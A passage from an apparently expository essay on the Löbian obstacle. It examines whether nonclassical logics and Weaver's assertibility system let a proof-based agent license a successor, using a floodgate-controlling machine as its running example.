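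Each of these lets a parent verify a wider range of weaker successors, but not a successor that uses the parent's own theory, because Gödel's theorem applies to the strengthened theories too.

Using KF instead has a different drawback. The logician William Reinhardt suggested treating KF as an instrument and trusting only the sentences that it proves to be true. Halbach and Horsten show that the proofs of those sentences often have to include lines that KF does not prove to be true. If an arithmetical sentence has a KF proof in which KF proves *every* line to be true, Peano arithmetic already proves the sentence. A parent that accepted only such proofs from its successor would therefore gain no new arithmetical theorems from KF's extra strength.

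Feferman complained that in partial logic "nothing like sustained ordinary reasoning can be carried on". Rumfitt (2023), in *In defence of PKF*, replies that proving a lot of mathematics is only one purpose of a theory of truth. He thinks PKF captures an ordinary notion of truth, on which a sentence is true if things are as it says they are, and the liar sentence fails to say anything. That is a good defence of PKF as an account of truth, but a parent that has to verify its successors needs a theory that can prove a lot of mathematics.

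### Belief and choice without a truth value

Someone who rejects excluded middle for a sentence still needs an attitude towards it. Field and others hold that if you ought to believe that φ is indeterminate, you ought to reject both φ and its negation. Rejecting φ here means having a low degree of belief in it, which does not require a high degree of belief in its negation.

Caie argues against this with an imagined agent, Alpha, which always knows what it believes. Let β be a sentence that is true exactly when Alpha does not believe that β is true. Alpha should have consistent beliefs and believe whatever its evidence makes certain.

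1. If Alpha does not believe that β is true, it knows this. Its evidence then makes it certain that β is true, so it ought to believe that.
2. If Alpha does believe that β is true, it knows this too, and can work out that β is not true. It then violates one of the two requirements.
3. If every claim about belief is either true or false, one of these cases must hold. Caie avoids the dilemma by letting it be indeterminate whether Alpha believes that β is true.
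4. Alpha can tell that this is indeterminate, and can infer that β is indeterminate. Field's rule now tells Alpha to reject β, and therefore not to believe it, which leads back to case 1.

Being agnostic about β also leads back to case 1, since it means not believing β. Caie concludes that when φ is indeterminate, it should be indeterminate whether a rational agent believes φ.

This is hard to apply to a proof-based agent. Caie concedes that belief perhaps cannot be indeterminate in this way if each belief is a separate mental state. He prefers to treat an agent's beliefs as a single state that rules some possibilities in and others out. A theorem-prover, however, stores its results one by one, and it is definite whether it has proved a given sentence by noon. It can avoid Alpha's dilemma more simply, because nothing requires it to prove everything its evidence supports. If we replace "believes"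 with "proves", β becomes Gödel's sentence, which a sound classical theory leaves unproved.

Caie also shows that an agent with indeterminate beliefs can still calculate expected utility. The agent multiplies the value of each outcome by its confidence in the corresponding state of the world and adds the results. This works even if some sentences have no truth value in some possibilities, as long as the states cover all the possibilities without overlapping, and the available actions do too. Such an agent could choose between gates when it has no proof about either, but it would no longer be following the action criterion, because it would be acting on expectations instead of proof.

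In *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, the philosopher Robert Williams (2014) studies choices where the facts themselves leave something open, such as whether a reddish-orange patch is red when it is neither clearly red nor clearly not red. Williams argues that a rational agent has to settle such indeterminacy arbitrarily when it matters to a choice, and that each such choice then constrains the agent's later ones. For example, a person sorting paint samples could call the patch red and then keep calling it red.

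A parent could check that its successor records these arbitrary decisions and follows them. But the parent can't know in advance how the successor will settle each case, so it would have to prove G for every way of settling them before it could license the successor. Arbitrary choices also don't help with ordinary unknowns, such as whether the wall will hold.

### When doing nothing is also dangerous

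The action criterion always permits doing nothing, so refusing to act on a statement with no truth value is safe only if nothing bad happens while the agent waits.

Suppose somebody has already put notice 1000, which is paradoxical, on the board, and the machine can't remove it. G requires every notice to be true, so no action can make G true. The machine has no proof that opening any gate achieves G, apart from vacuous proofs about actions it will not take. If the river is rising, the machine keeps the gates shut because of this one notice until the water goes over the wall. G would have been neither true nor false if the machine had opened the gates, but it is false once the valley floods.

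The designers could require a proof for inaction as well. Doing nothing would then get no special treatment, but "if the machine does nothing, then G" has no proof either. The criterion would therefore permit no option, although the gates still have to be in some position. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams considers a moral version of this problem, in which an agent needs guidance even though it is indeterminate what the agent ought to do. In *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, he argues that choices between conflicting values work the same way. On that view, a machine that must flood either a farm or a road may face indeterminacy even if no sentence in its theory is paradoxical.

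A natural remedy is a fallback rule, such as "if the statement that opening gate 2 achieves G is a gap, open gate 2 halfway". The agent can't apply this rule by proving its condition, because in K3, when a sentence is a gap (neither true nor false), the statement that it is a gap is also a gap. The designers can describe gaps from outside, in classical logic, as Kripke did. The agent can also recognise some gaps from its own proofs. Rumfitt shows that PKF can derive the liar sentence and its negation from each other, which marks the liar sentence as a gap. But when the agent lacks a proof, it usually hasn't found one yet or the theory is too weak.

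A deadline avoids the need to tell these cases apart. The designers could tell the machine to open gate 2 halfway if it has found no proof by six o'clock. Whether it has found one by then is a definite fact, so a parent can reason about the rule classically. The designers would still need to show separately that opening gate 2 halfway is acceptable.

Another option is to split the goal, so that protecting the valley takes priority over the notice board. A paradoxical notice then can't keep the gates shut. But the first goal is now only about water, so gaps in the truth predicate no longer affect it, and the parent again faces the Löbian obstacle when it tries to license a successor to pursue that goal.

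## Logics that restrict reusing premises or chaining proofs

LP and K3 each add a third truth value, but LP loses detachment and K3 loses conditional proof, and the parent needs both. *Substructural* logics keep the principles for "not", "and" and "if" largely unchanged and restrict how a proof uses its premises and results. In some, a proof cannot count two uses of a premise as one. In others, it cannot use an earlier result as a premise.

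### Structural rules

Logicians state these restrictions with *sequents*. The sequent "b, b → G ⊢ G" means that G follows from the premises to the left of the sign ⊢. With nothing on the left, "⊢ G" means that G is a theorem. The order of the premises doesn't matter but repetition does, so "b, b ⊢ G" records a proof that uses b twice. *Structural rules* operate on the list of premises, whatever sentences it contains:

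- *Weakening* adds an unused premise. It leads from "⊢ G" to "b ⊢ G".
- *Contraction* merges two copies of a premise. It leads from "b, b ⊢ G" to "b ⊢ G".
- *Cut* joins two proofs. It leads from "b ⊢ c" and "c ⊢ G" to "b ⊢ G", so anyone who proves a lemma c and then uses it is making a cut.

*Non-contractability and Revenge* (Murzi and Rossi, 2018) shows that the liar paradox uses both contraction and cut. Let L be the sentence "L is not true", and suppose that L and "L is true" always imply each other.

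1. L is true, L ⊢ ⊥, because L denies that L is true.
2. L is true, L is true ⊢ ⊥, because whatever follows from L also follows from "L is true".
3. L is true ⊢ ⊥, by contraction.
4. ⊢ L, because line 3 refutes "L is true", and L is its negation.
5. ⊢ L is true, from 4.
6. ⊢ ⊥, by cut, from 5 and 3.

Without contraction, the argument stops at line 2. Without cut, it stops at line 5, with L proved and refuted but no proof of ⊥.

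### Truth without contraction

*Affine logic* keeps weakening and cut but drops contraction, so "A and A" can be stronger than A because it supplies two copies of the premise. *Truth without contra(di)ction* (Zardini 2011) bases a theory of truth on dropping contraction. The theory treats φ and "φ is true" as equivalent for every φ, and it keeps the law of excluded middle and the principle that valid arguments preserve truth. Zardini motivates the restriction by suggesting that paradoxical sentences express "unstable" states of affairs.

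Zardini's consistency proof gives instructions for removing the cuts from any proof, but *A note on the cut-elimination proof in "truth without contra(di)ction"* (2020) found that they do not work for universally quantified sentences. The parent needs such sentences to generalise over the successor's actions. A noncontractive theory of truth can still have quantifiers. According to *Non-contractive logics, Paradoxes, and Multiplicative Quantifiers* (2022), the standard procedure for removing cuts from first-order affine logic still works when unrestricted rules for truth are added.

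### The licensing inference contracts

Written as sequents, the parent's argument about an action b has six lines.

1. b ⊢ □(b → G), by the successor's design.
2. □(b → G) ⊢ b → G, by release.
3. b ⊢ b → G, by cut.
4. b, b ⊢ G, by detachment.
5. b ⊢ G, by **contraction**.
6. ⊢ b → G, by conditional proof.

Affine logic allows the first four lines but not the fifth, so licensing uses a rule that the designers removed to stop the paradox.

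No other affine argument from the same two premises can avoid this. Jan Łukasiewicz's three-valued logic obeys all the rules of affine logic, so we can use it as a test. Its values are 1, ½ and 0. A conditional has value 1 if its consequent's value is at least as high as its antecedent's. Otherwise, its value is 1 minus the difference between the two.

| Sentence | Value |
|---|---|
| b | ½ |
| G | 0 |
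| b → G | ½ |
| □(b → G) | ½ |
| b → □(b → G), the design | 1 |
| □(b → G) → (b → G), release | 1 |

Both premises are fully true here, so an argument may use them any number of times, but b → G has only the value ½.

### Reusing the fact that an action was taken

In the table, b has the middle value. The designers may object that "the successor opened gate 3" is an ordinary physical fact, which one can write in a log and consult twice. Noncontractive logics can accommodate this. Murzi and Rossi cite Zardini's theorem that a sentence φ obeys contraction exactly when the theory proves "if φ, then φ and φ" and "if φ or φ, then φ". The designers could add these as axioms for every sentence about gates and water levels, and the parent could then complete all six lines.

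Unfortunately, it could complete the six lines for every action b, even opening all the floodgates at once, because they use nothing about b except the successor's rule and the permission to reuse b. The resulting theorem is itself a proof that such an action is safe, so the successor can find it and open the gates. The parent wrongly takes the theorem as reassurance, expecting the successor never to find such a proof.

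This argument follows the proof of Löb's theorem, with the successor's design replacing the diagonal lemma. Suppose the successor takes b if and only if it finds a proof of b → G. Let S be the sentence b → G. Then b is equivalent to □S, so S is equivalent to □S → G, the self-referential sentence in Löb's proof. After line 6, T proves □S by necessitation. It can then prove that the successor will take b and that G holds.

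Allowing reuse for actions but not for provability statements doesn't stop the argument. The distinction is impossible for this successor, because b and □S are equivalent and so must have the same status. It is possible for a more cautious successor, which acts on only some of its proofs, but the argument still goes through because line 5 contracts b and never contracts □(b → G).

There is also little reason to restrict them. A provability statement is about a computation. Anyone who has found a proof can copy it, and a stored proof is not unstable in Zardini's sense.

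The mathematics of contraction-free theories partly supports this. *Light Affine Set Theory* (Terui, 2004) studies a set theory in which every condition defines a set, a principle that leads to Russell's paradox in classical logic. In this theory, "t = u" implies "t = u and t = u", so a proof can use an equation more than once. The theory can also represent every computable function, and for each particular input it proves that the output can only be one particular number. A proof can therefore reuse a proof checker's verdict on any particular candidate proof.

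Reusing □φ is harder, because □φ means that some number codes a proof of φ, without specifying which number. For any set whose members a program can list, Terui's theory has a formula that it proves of exactly those members. The theory's own theorems form such a set, so it can have a formula □φ that it proves exactly when it proves φ. This gives release as a rule, but the parent needs the conditional □φ → φ. Terui describes contraction-free set theories as able to describe a lot but prove very little, and compares them to an arithmetic without induction. A theory strong enough to reason about all the successor's possible proofs may bring contraction back, as happened with Restall's arithmetic, which turned out to be classical.

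### A marker for reusable premises

*Linear logic*, introduced by Jean-Yves Girard, allows contraction only for premises marked with "!". In its usual form, !A also implies A, so one can copy !A any number of times and then remove the markers.

Terui shows that his set theory would be inconsistent if it allowed both reusing !A and inferring A from !A. The theory contains a sentence D that is equivalent to !¬D. If !A implies A, then one copy of !¬D gives ¬D, and a second copy gives D by the equivalence. Contraction lets a single copy be used twice, so !¬D alone leads to a contradiction. Since D is equivalent to !¬D, this proves ¬D. The theory can mark a theorem as reusable, so it also proves !¬D, which completes the contradiction.

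Zardini's quantifiers have a similar problem. His "for all x" acts as a conjunction that supplies a separate copy for each object. If x does not occur in A, then "for all x, A" is an endless supply of copies of A. One can split this supply into two endless supplies or take a single copy from it, and the argument about D needs nothing more.

Light affine set theory keeps contraction for !A but drops the inference from !A to A. Instead, Terui lets !A imply §A, where § is a second marker. A proof generally cannot duplicate §A, or remove the § inside a supposition. These limits keep the theory consistent. They also keep its computations short, in that the theory can prove a function on binary strings total if and only if a computer can calculate it in polynomial time.

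If the parent has derived b, b ⊢ G, these rules let it prove !b → §G. This doesn't license the successor, because the successor's action supplies b without a marker, and the criterion requires G without one. Terui proves that if §G is a theorem, then so is G, but the parent has derived §G only by assuming !b. Similarly, one can derive two copies of "t is a number" from one, but only under a §.

The designers could change the criterion so that each agent acts on a proof of !b → §G. If they also add release, the parent can prove !b, !b ⊢ §G and then contract the two copies of !b into one, because !b is reusable. But it can do this for every b, so the new criterion permits opening all the gates, as the old one did.

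### Describing the safe sentences

Murzi and Rossi argue that even if contraction causes trouble for only a few sentences, a noncontractive theory can't describe its other sentences in general terms and reason classically about them. Call a sentence *contractably true* if it is true and obeys contraction, and let K be a sentence equivalent to "K is not contractably true".

1. The theory can show that contracting on K would lead to absurdity, so it proves that K does not obey contraction.
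2. A sentence that does not obey contraction is not contractably true. So K is not contractably true, and this is K itself.
3. The theory has now proved K. It can repeat that proof whenever it needs another copy, so K does obey contraction.
4. Lines 1 and 3 contradict each other, and in this logic a contradiction implies everything.

A defender could resist line 1 by distinguishing infinitely many notions of reusability, such as reusable once and reusable twice. Murzi and Rossi reply that this abandons the diagnosis that contraction in general causes the paradoxes. The designers can avoid the dispute by listing the reusable sentences individually or selecting them by their vocabulary. But licensing works only if the reusable sentences include those about the successor's actions, and release then licenses every action.

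In *Noncontractive Classical Logic*, Rosenblatt (2019) grants that theories that drop cut have the advantage in the existing literature, and sketches a noncontractive theory in response.

### Keeping every classical inference

The best-known logic without cut is *strict-tolerant* logic, or ST. *Reaching transparent truth* (Cobreros, Égré and colleagues, 2013) builds it from Kripke's fixed points. ST uses the same three values and the same tables for "not", "and" and "or" as K3 and LP, and differs from them only in its definition of a counterexample.

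| Logic | Premises in a counterexample | Conclusion in a counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| K3 | all have value 1 | ½ or 0 |
| LP | each has value 1 or ½ | 0 |
| ST | all have value 1 | 0 |

A sentence holds *strictly* if its value is 1 and *tolerantly* if its value is 1 or ½. An argument is valid in ST if its conclusion holds tolerantly whenever its premises all hold strictly. More arguments are valid in ST than in K3, which requires the conclusion to hold strictly. Cobreros and colleagues show that every classical inference is valid in ST, even for sentences about truth, and that φ and "φ is true" are interchangeable. Contraction and conditional proof are also valid, so ST removes the obstacle that the parent met in K3.

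Two valid arguments don't always combine into a third. The liar sentence L always has the value ½, so no argument with L as a premise or conclusion can have a counterexample. "The river is low" therefore implies L, and L implies "the wall has collapsed", but "the river is low" does not imply "the wall has collapsed". *Sequent calculi for first-order ST* (2026) likewise says that in theories of truth, L is a theorem and everything follows from L, but one can't join the two derivations.

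The same happens with detachment. ST validates the argument from A and A ⊃ B to B, where ⊃ is again the material conditional, yet A and A ⊃ B can both be theorems when B is not. For example, L and "if L, then the wall has collapsed" are both theorems because they hold tolerantly, but detachment requires premises that hold strictly.

Cobreros and colleagues deny that this makes ST weaker than classical logic. They point out that adding new valid arguments to almost any logic makes it violate some principle about combining arguments. This is a fair point about the word "classical", but a proof-based agent can't build on its own results without the particular principle that fails in ST.

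### Lemmas and actions

Suppose the machine at the dam has proved "if I open gate 2, the successor has a proof that the spillway is clear" and "if the successor has a proof that the spillway is clear, then G". In ordinary logic it would combine these to prove "if I open gate 2, then G", and open the gate. In ST it can't combine them automatically, because the statement they share may have the value ½. It would have to find a proof of "if I open gate 2, then G" that doesn't go through a lemma.

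Gentzen showed that any proof in pure classical logic can be made direct by removing every cut, though the direct proof can be far longer. His theorem no longer guarantees a direct proof once a theory has special axioms or rules for truth and provability.

The machine could instead label each lemma "strict" or "tolerant." Cobreros and colleagues note that detachment is safe if at least one of its two premises holds strictly, and that inferences valid in LP can safely follow any ST argument. The machine could therefore use a strict lemma as a premise anywhere, but a tolerant lemma only in LP's inferences, unless a strict lemma accompanied it. This scheme is workable, but the machine would then use K3 to prove its strict lemmas and LP to extend its tolerant ones, and neither logic licensed the successor when considered earlier.

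A theorem is the conclusion of an argument with no premises, so in both ST and LP it only has to hold tolerantly. The two logics therefore have exactly the same theorems over the same models. Because the action criterion depends only on theorems, an agent that switches from LP to ST without changing its axioms may take exactly the same actions as before, including switching on the device that opens the gates if it finds a proof of its own success.

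Acting on a theorem is nevertheless sound for most actions. If T proves a ⊃ G and the agent takes a, then a holds strictly, so G holds at least tolerantly. If G can only be true or false, then G is true. This reasoning assumes that some model of T matches the real situation, and no model does in the case of the device.

Cobreros and colleagues suggest that people can assert sentences strictly or tolerantly, and that one may assert the liar sentence and its negation only tolerantly. The designers could let the agent act only on theorems that hold strictly. This would stop the agent from using the device, but it would also make the agent's logic K3.

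Dittrich (2017) makes a related complaint about ST in *The inadequacy of nontransitive solutions to paradox*. He distinguishes a theory that proves and refutes the same sentence, which he calls weakly inconsistent, from one that derives an outright contradiction from no premises. Dropping cut prevents only the outright contradiction. In *The Final Cut*, Zardini also objects that theories of truth based on ST prove things that seem repugnant in themselves, even if nothing further follows from them. The device supports this objection, since the agent can cause a flood by acting on a single theorem.

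### Statements about the agent's own proofs

Defenders of ST reply that ordinary reasoning is safe because cut fails only where paradox is involved. Cobreros and colleagues make this precise. Suppose that b implies c and c implies G, but b does not imply G. Then some model makes b true and G false, and every such model gives c the value ½. If one of these models made c true or false, one of the two original arguments would be invalid.

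This is a good defence for lemmas about sluices and sensors. But in the licensing inference, the cut at line 3 is on □(b ⊃ G), and we can work out that formula's value. Suppose the successor's design and release are both axioms that hold at least tolerantly, and take any model where b has value 1 and G has value 0.

1. b ⊃ G then has value 0.
2. The design, b ⊃ □(b ⊃ G), holds tolerantly, so □(b ⊃ G) has value ½ or 1.
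3. Release, □(b ⊃ G) ⊃ (b ⊃ G), holds tolerantly, so □(b ⊃ G) has value ½ or 0.
4. So □(b ⊃ G) has value ½.

Cut fails exactly when such a model exists, so in that case the parent can't apply it. If no such model exists, b ⊃ G already holds at least tolerantly in every model, and the parent didn't need the successor's proof. Recovering ordinary reasoning therefore doesn't help the parent justify any new action.

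The designers might insist that the description of the successor holds strictly, since they built the machine and know how it works. In the model above, □(b ⊃ G) would then have value 1 and release would be false, so the axioms rule that model out. This holds for every action b, so the parent can now license the successor, but T also proves that opening all the floodgates at once is safe. The same happens if the designers declare that provability statements always have an ordinary value. Barrio, Pailos and Szmuc, in *A recovery operator for non-transitive approaches*, add a symbol to ST that marks where cut is safe. If T's axioms applied that mark to □(b ⊃ G) for every action b, every action would pass the criterion.

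Cobreros and colleagues also describe a version of their theory built on the standard model of Peano arithmetic. In this version, every arithmetical sentence has an ordinary value, and only sentences about truth can have the value ½. Cut is then safe for provability statements, so the agent can combine its lemmas about proofs as freely as a classical agent, but it is still subject to Löb's theorem, like any agent that keeps arithmetic classical. *A Nontransitive Theory of Truth Over PA* (Dittrich 2021) also adds nontransitive truth to Peano arithmetic.

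## Licensing actions by assertibility instead of truth

Weaver keeps arithmetic classical and accepts that his agent can't prove release. The agent instead proves that every theorem of its theory is *assertible*, and its designers relax the action criterion so that this is enough for it to act.

### What assertible means

A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification. In mathematics this is a proof in the everyday sense, an argument that compels anyone who follows it to accept the conclusion. It need not be a proof in any particular formal system. In Weaver's systems □A means "A is assertible", so provability needs a separate notation, Prov A.

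A sentence and the claim that it is assertible are different statements. Weaver (2011), in *The semantic conception of proof*, imagines a program that takes three numbers a, b, c and an exponent n of at least 3, works out aⁿ + bⁿ and cⁿ, and prints a check that they differ. Fermat's last theorem is true, so the program prints a correct proof for every input. Nobody would accept the program as a proof of the theorem, because its existence gives no reason to think it always succeeds.

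Six axioms govern □, which applies to the codes of sentences, including sentences that contain □.

| Name | Axiom |
|---|---|
| Disjunction | □(A ∨ B) ↔ (□A ∨ □B) |
| Conjunction | □(A ∧ B) ↔ (□A ∧ □B) |
| Existence | (for some n, □A(n)) → □(for some n, A(n)) |
| Generalisation | □(for all n, A(n)) ↔ (for all n, □A(n)) |
| Distribution | □(A → B) → (□A → □B) |
| Capture | A → □A |

Weaver defends capture by requiring proofs to be recognisable as proofs, so that anyone who has a proof of A can also show that A has one. The generalisation axiom infers from separate proofs of A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on that "for all n, A(n)" has a proof, which Weaver accepts only if proofs may be infinitely long. Assertible sentences therefore include many that no one could establish. Since arithmetic is classical, each arithmetical sentence or its negation holds, and capture makes one of the two assertible.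 *On sequents of Σ formulas* (2017) uses a stricter notion of assertibility, relative to a chosen theory, that keeps capture only for a limited class of sentences.

Release, □A → A, is missing from the table because Weaver thinks any justification for it is circular. *Constructive truth and circularity* (Weaver 2009) explains that release would need a method for turning every proof that A has a proof into a proof of A. Such a method works only if all proofs are sound, including those that use release. One can safely add to a trusted theory an axiom that the *old* theory is consistent, but by Gödel's second theorem, a theory with an axiom asserting its own consistency is inconsistent.

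The logic is *intuitionistic*, so it does not assume "A or not A" for every sentence. Weaver doubts this law for sentences about assertibility, because two purported proofs could each depend on whether the other is valid, and then both might lack a definite status. He adds the law as an axiom for each sentence of ordinary arithmetic.

### "This sentence is not assertible"

Let L be a sentence equivalent to ¬□L, and write ⊥ for 0 = 1.

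1. Suppose L. Then ¬□L, by the equivalence.
2. Capture gives □L from the same supposition, which is a contradiction. So ¬L.
3. ¬¬□L, from 2 by the equivalence.
4. □¬L, from 2 by capture.
5. □L → □⊥, because if L and ¬L are both assertible, so is ⊥.

The argument stops here because intuitionistic logic does not let us cancel the double negation in line 3. In classical logic, cancelling it would give □L, and line 5 would then give □⊥.

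Release would restore the contradiction. If □L implied L, then ¬L would give ¬□L, which is L again. Excluded middle would be slightly less harmful. It gives either □L or ¬□L. In the first case, □⊥ follows from line 5, and in the second, it follows from the contradiction with line 3. The theory would then prove that 0 = 1 is assertible, without proving 0 = 1.

Even without either principle, the theory proves ¬¬□⊥, an odd result that Weaver accepts. If ⊥ were not assertible, line 5 would give ¬□L, contradicting line 3. Since □⊥ implies □A for every sentence A, the theory also proves ¬¬□A for every A. An agent that reasons this way can use assertibility to approve an action but never to rule one out, because a proof that some A is not assertible would contradict ¬¬□A.

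Weaver's axioms supply the derivability conditions for □, with capture providing both necessitation and iteration. Löb's theorem therefore applies to □ as well as to Prov, so the theory can prove □A → A only for sentences A that it already proves.

### How the theory vouches for its own theorems

Let S be a theory in the language of arithmetic that extends Peano arithmetic and has a computable list of axioms. Weaver builds a larger theory, S□, by adding the symbol □, its six axioms, and induction for formulas that contain □. He then adds a *jump axiom*, which states that all the axioms so far are assertible.

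S□ proves, as a single sentence about all its theorems, that if S□ proves A then A is assertible. Weaver calls this *assertible soundness*. The proof is an induction on the length of proofs in S□:

1. The jump axiom makes the other axioms assertible.
2. Capture makes the jump axiom itself assertible.
3. If A and A → B are assertible, distribution makes B assertible. The generalisation axiom handles the same step when A and B contain variables.
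4. So every line of every proof in S□ is assertible.

With an unrestricted truth predicate, the induction fails at step 3, as Field argued. If we use the assertibility operator □ instead, we can safely affirm that step by distribution, because □ lacks release.

S□ also proves that its own consistency is assertible, though by Gödel's theorem it cannot prove that it is consistent. As in the argument against the stronger rule of release, S□ can prove for every n that it proves "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1". Assertible soundness makes each of these sentences assertible, and the generalisation axiom then makes it assertible that no n codes a proof of 0 = 1.

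The same method shows that release for *provability* is assertible. Take any sentence A and any number p. If p codes a proof of A, then S□ proves A. If p does not code a proof of A, S□ proves by calculation that it does not. Either way, S□ proves "if p codes a proof of A, then A". Since S□ proves that this holds for every p, it proves □(Prov A → A). The principle that the parent needed at step 3 of the licensing inference is therefore assertible in S□, though not provable.

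These results are useful only if S□ doesn't also prove false sentences assertible. Weaver shows that it doesn't if S is *sound*, meaning that its axioms are true statements about the ordinary numbers. In that case, if A is a false sentence of arithmetic, S□ does not prove A, □A, □□A, or A with any finite number of boxes in front.

The proof of this safety theorem sorts sentences into stages of falsehood:

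- At stage 0, the false sentences of arithmetic count as false, and no sentence that begins with □ does.
- At each later stage, □A counts as false if A did at the stage before.
- A → B counts as false once there has been a stage at which B was false and A was not.
- A sentence that has become false stays false.

Weaver checks that no axiom ever becomes false, and that applying detachment to two sentences that never become false gives another that never does. So no theorem becomes false at any stage. Since 0 = 1 is false at stage 0, □(0 = 1) at stage 1, □□(0 = 1) at stage 2, and so on, none of these sentences is a theorem.

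Capture never becomes false at any stage, because □A becomes false only after A has. The principles that Weaver rejects do fail. Release for 0 = 1 fails at stage 0, because 0 = 1 is already false and □(0 = 1) isn't yet. Excluded middle for □(0 = 1) fails at stage 1, because both □(0 = 1) and its negation have become false by then.

Some of Weaver's other systems include release as a rule, so that one can conclude A from a proof of □A. He leaves it out of S□ because it would complicate assertible soundness. If a proof used the rule k times, its theorem could be shown assertible only with k extra boxes.

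### The box rule and four problems of trust

Weaver changes the agent's instructions by adding the *box rule*, under which □A licenses any action that A licenses. A proof of □(a → G) or of □□(a → G) now permits the action a. Weaver applies the rule to four kinds of trust.

*Naturalistic trust among AIs* illustrates *naturalistic trust* with an AI that finds a useful lemma displayed by an automated theorem prover using the same system as the AI. With S□, the AI can conclude that the lemma is assertible and reason further from it. If the AI proves that the lemma implies a → G, then capture and distribution give □(a → G), and the box rule permits a.

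In *reflective trust*, the proof of A is too long to write out, but assertible soundness gives □A, and the agent can act on □A.

*Reflectively coherent trust* concerns an agent that has proved "for every n, I can prove A(n)" but cannot prove "for every n, A(n)". Assertible soundness lets the agent infer from the first claim that "for every n, A(n) is assertible". The generalisation axiom then makes "for every n, A(n)" itself assertible, and the agent may act on it.

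In *disjunctive trust*, the agent has proved "A, or I can prove A" but does not know which. Weaver gave an example in an interview with Muehlhauser (2014), *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency*. A spaceship builder must first show that the ship won't blow up. The builder proves that the ship is safe if the Riemann hypothesis, then an open problem, is true, and that a proof of its safety exists if the hypothesis is false. With S□ the builder gets □A either way, from capture if the hypothesis is true and from assertible soundness if it is false.

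The box rule removes a □ only from the front of a whole sentence, so it avoids two errors that can arise from deleting every mention of provability in a theorem. The first is that a theorem can become false, as Weaver shows. Peano arithmetic proves "if Peano arithmetic proves its own consistency, then it proves 0 = 1". Deleting both mentions of provability leaves "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false. The second is that consistent theorems can come to contradict each other. *Reasoning about constructive concepts* (Weaver 2011) describes a consistent system for discussing Russell's paradox that proves both ¬¬(R ∈ R) and R ∈ R → □⊥, where R is the concept of not provably falling under oneself. Without the □, the second formula becomes equivalent to ¬(R ∈ R), which contradicts the first.

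The safety theorem shows that the rule meets the outer requirement for a large class of conditions. If S is sound and a → G is a sentence of arithmetic, then S□ proves □(a → G), with any finite number of boxes in front, only when a → G is true. If the agent then takes action a, G comes about.

The rule also permits some useful actions that the original criterion forbids. One is switching on the earlier device, which floods the valley only if it finds a proof, in the agent's theory, that using the device achieves the goal. Let u mean that the agent uses the device, and let G mean that the device finds no proof of u → G. Assume that S□ can check by computation whether the agent uses the device.

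1. Suppose u → G is false. Then the agent uses the device, and the device finds a proof of u → G.
2. S□ can confirm both facts by calculation, so it proves u and ¬G. It also proves u → G, so it is inconsistent.
3. S□ can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if S□ is consistent, then u → G".
4. S□ proves that its consistency is assertible. By capture and distribution, it proves □(u → G).

The box rule lets the agent switch on the device. The device searches for a proof of the unboxed u → G and never finds one, so the valley stays dry. An engineer could build a new device that also looks for proofs of u → G with boxes in front. An agent might use the new device whenever it may. If that agent found such a proof, u would be true and G false, which the safety theorem rules out. So no such proof exists, and the agent leaves the new device off.

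### Where the guarantee stops

Weaver's axioms barely constrain what counts as assertible. Weaver points out that any structure satisfying S also satisfies S□ if we count every sentence as assertible. Therefore, S□ proves no arithmetical sentence that S does not. All the agent's new permissions come from the box rule, not from new theorems about numbers.

Weaver had noticed the same thing about his earliest system, so he wanted a stronger result than consistency, namely that the system does not prove a contradiction to be constructively true. The safety theorem provides the corresponding guarantee for S□, but only to someone reasoning outside S□. S□ cannot prove the theorem, because the theorem implies that S□ is consistent. The designers may have good reason to trust □, but the agent relies on □ only because it follows the box rule.

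The guarantee needs soundness, which is a stronger condition than consistency. Let S be the earlier example of Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. S□ is then consistent if Peano arithmetic is. But S□ proves that 0 = 1 has a proof in S□, and assertible soundness gives □(0 = 1). Every sentence is then assertible, so this one false axiom about provability makes the box rule permit any action, including opening all the floodgates. Under the original criterion, the same axiom could mislead the agent about particular actions, but the theory would still not prove every sentence.

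The safety theorem covers only conditions in the language of arithmetic. Weaver regards arithmetic as a convenient setting and expects a version of the theorem to hold for the standard set theory ZFC if certain very large infinite sets exist. A theory of rivers and gates would need its own version, with axioms that are true of the river. The theorem does not guarantee safety for goals that mention assertibility.

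### Successors that act

The four kinds of trust all concern an agent that decides on its own action. Weaver's easiest proposal for a successor is to forbid it to act. The successor then only proves theorems, and the parent applies the box rule to its reports. For a machine that rewrites itself, the designers could restrict which parts of its program it may change.

A successor that acts is harder to license, especially if it also follows the box rule. It might act on a condition with any number of boxes in front, and the parent would not know how many. In the interview with Muehlhauser, Weaver suggests fixing the number for each generation. The parent takes an action a if it proves a → □⁹G, where □⁹G is G with nine boxes in front. Its successor must prove a → □⁸G, the next agent must prove a → □⁷G, and so on. Each agent can license the next because whatever its successor proves is assertible,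 which adds one box.

These finite chains are safe if S is sound and the actions and goal are arithmetical. Suppose S□ proves a → □⁹G but G is false. Then □⁹G becomes false at stage 9, and since theorems never become false, a must be false too. So if the agent takes a, G is true. But the last agent in the chain has no boxes left, so it cannot license a successor this way.

Weaver makes the chain endless by adding constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, …, with the axiom κₙ = κₙ₊₁ + 1 for every n. We can satisfy any finite number of these axioms by choosing a large enough value for κ₁. A proof of a contradiction could use only finitely many axioms, so the whole list is consistent with S. But κ₁ can't be an ordinary number, because repeatedly subtracting 1 from an ordinary number eventually reaches zero.

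The first agent, M₁, takes an action a if it proves a → □^κ₁ G, where the exponent is the number of boxes. Its successor M₂ needs a proof of a → □^κ₂ G. Weaver assumes, as before, that M₁ can prove M₂ will take some action once active. M₁ then reasons as follows.

1. Suppose M₁ activates M₂, and M₂ takes some action b.
2. By M₂'s design, Prov(b → □^κ₂ G).
3. By assertible soundness, □(b → □^κ₂ G).
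4. By capture, □b.
5. By distribution, □□^κ₂ G.
6. Since κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, this is □^κ₁ G.
7. The argument works for any b, so "if M₁ activates M₂, then □^κ₁ G". This is what M₁'s criterion demands.

In the original licensing inference, the parent needed release to take b → G out of the box and combine it with b. Here it uses capture to bring b into the box. The argument also doesn't prove that every action is safe, as the argument for trusting a successor did in logics without contraction. It shows that any action b of M₂ leads to □^κ₁ G, but M₂ needs □^κ₂ G, which has one box fewer, before it may take b.

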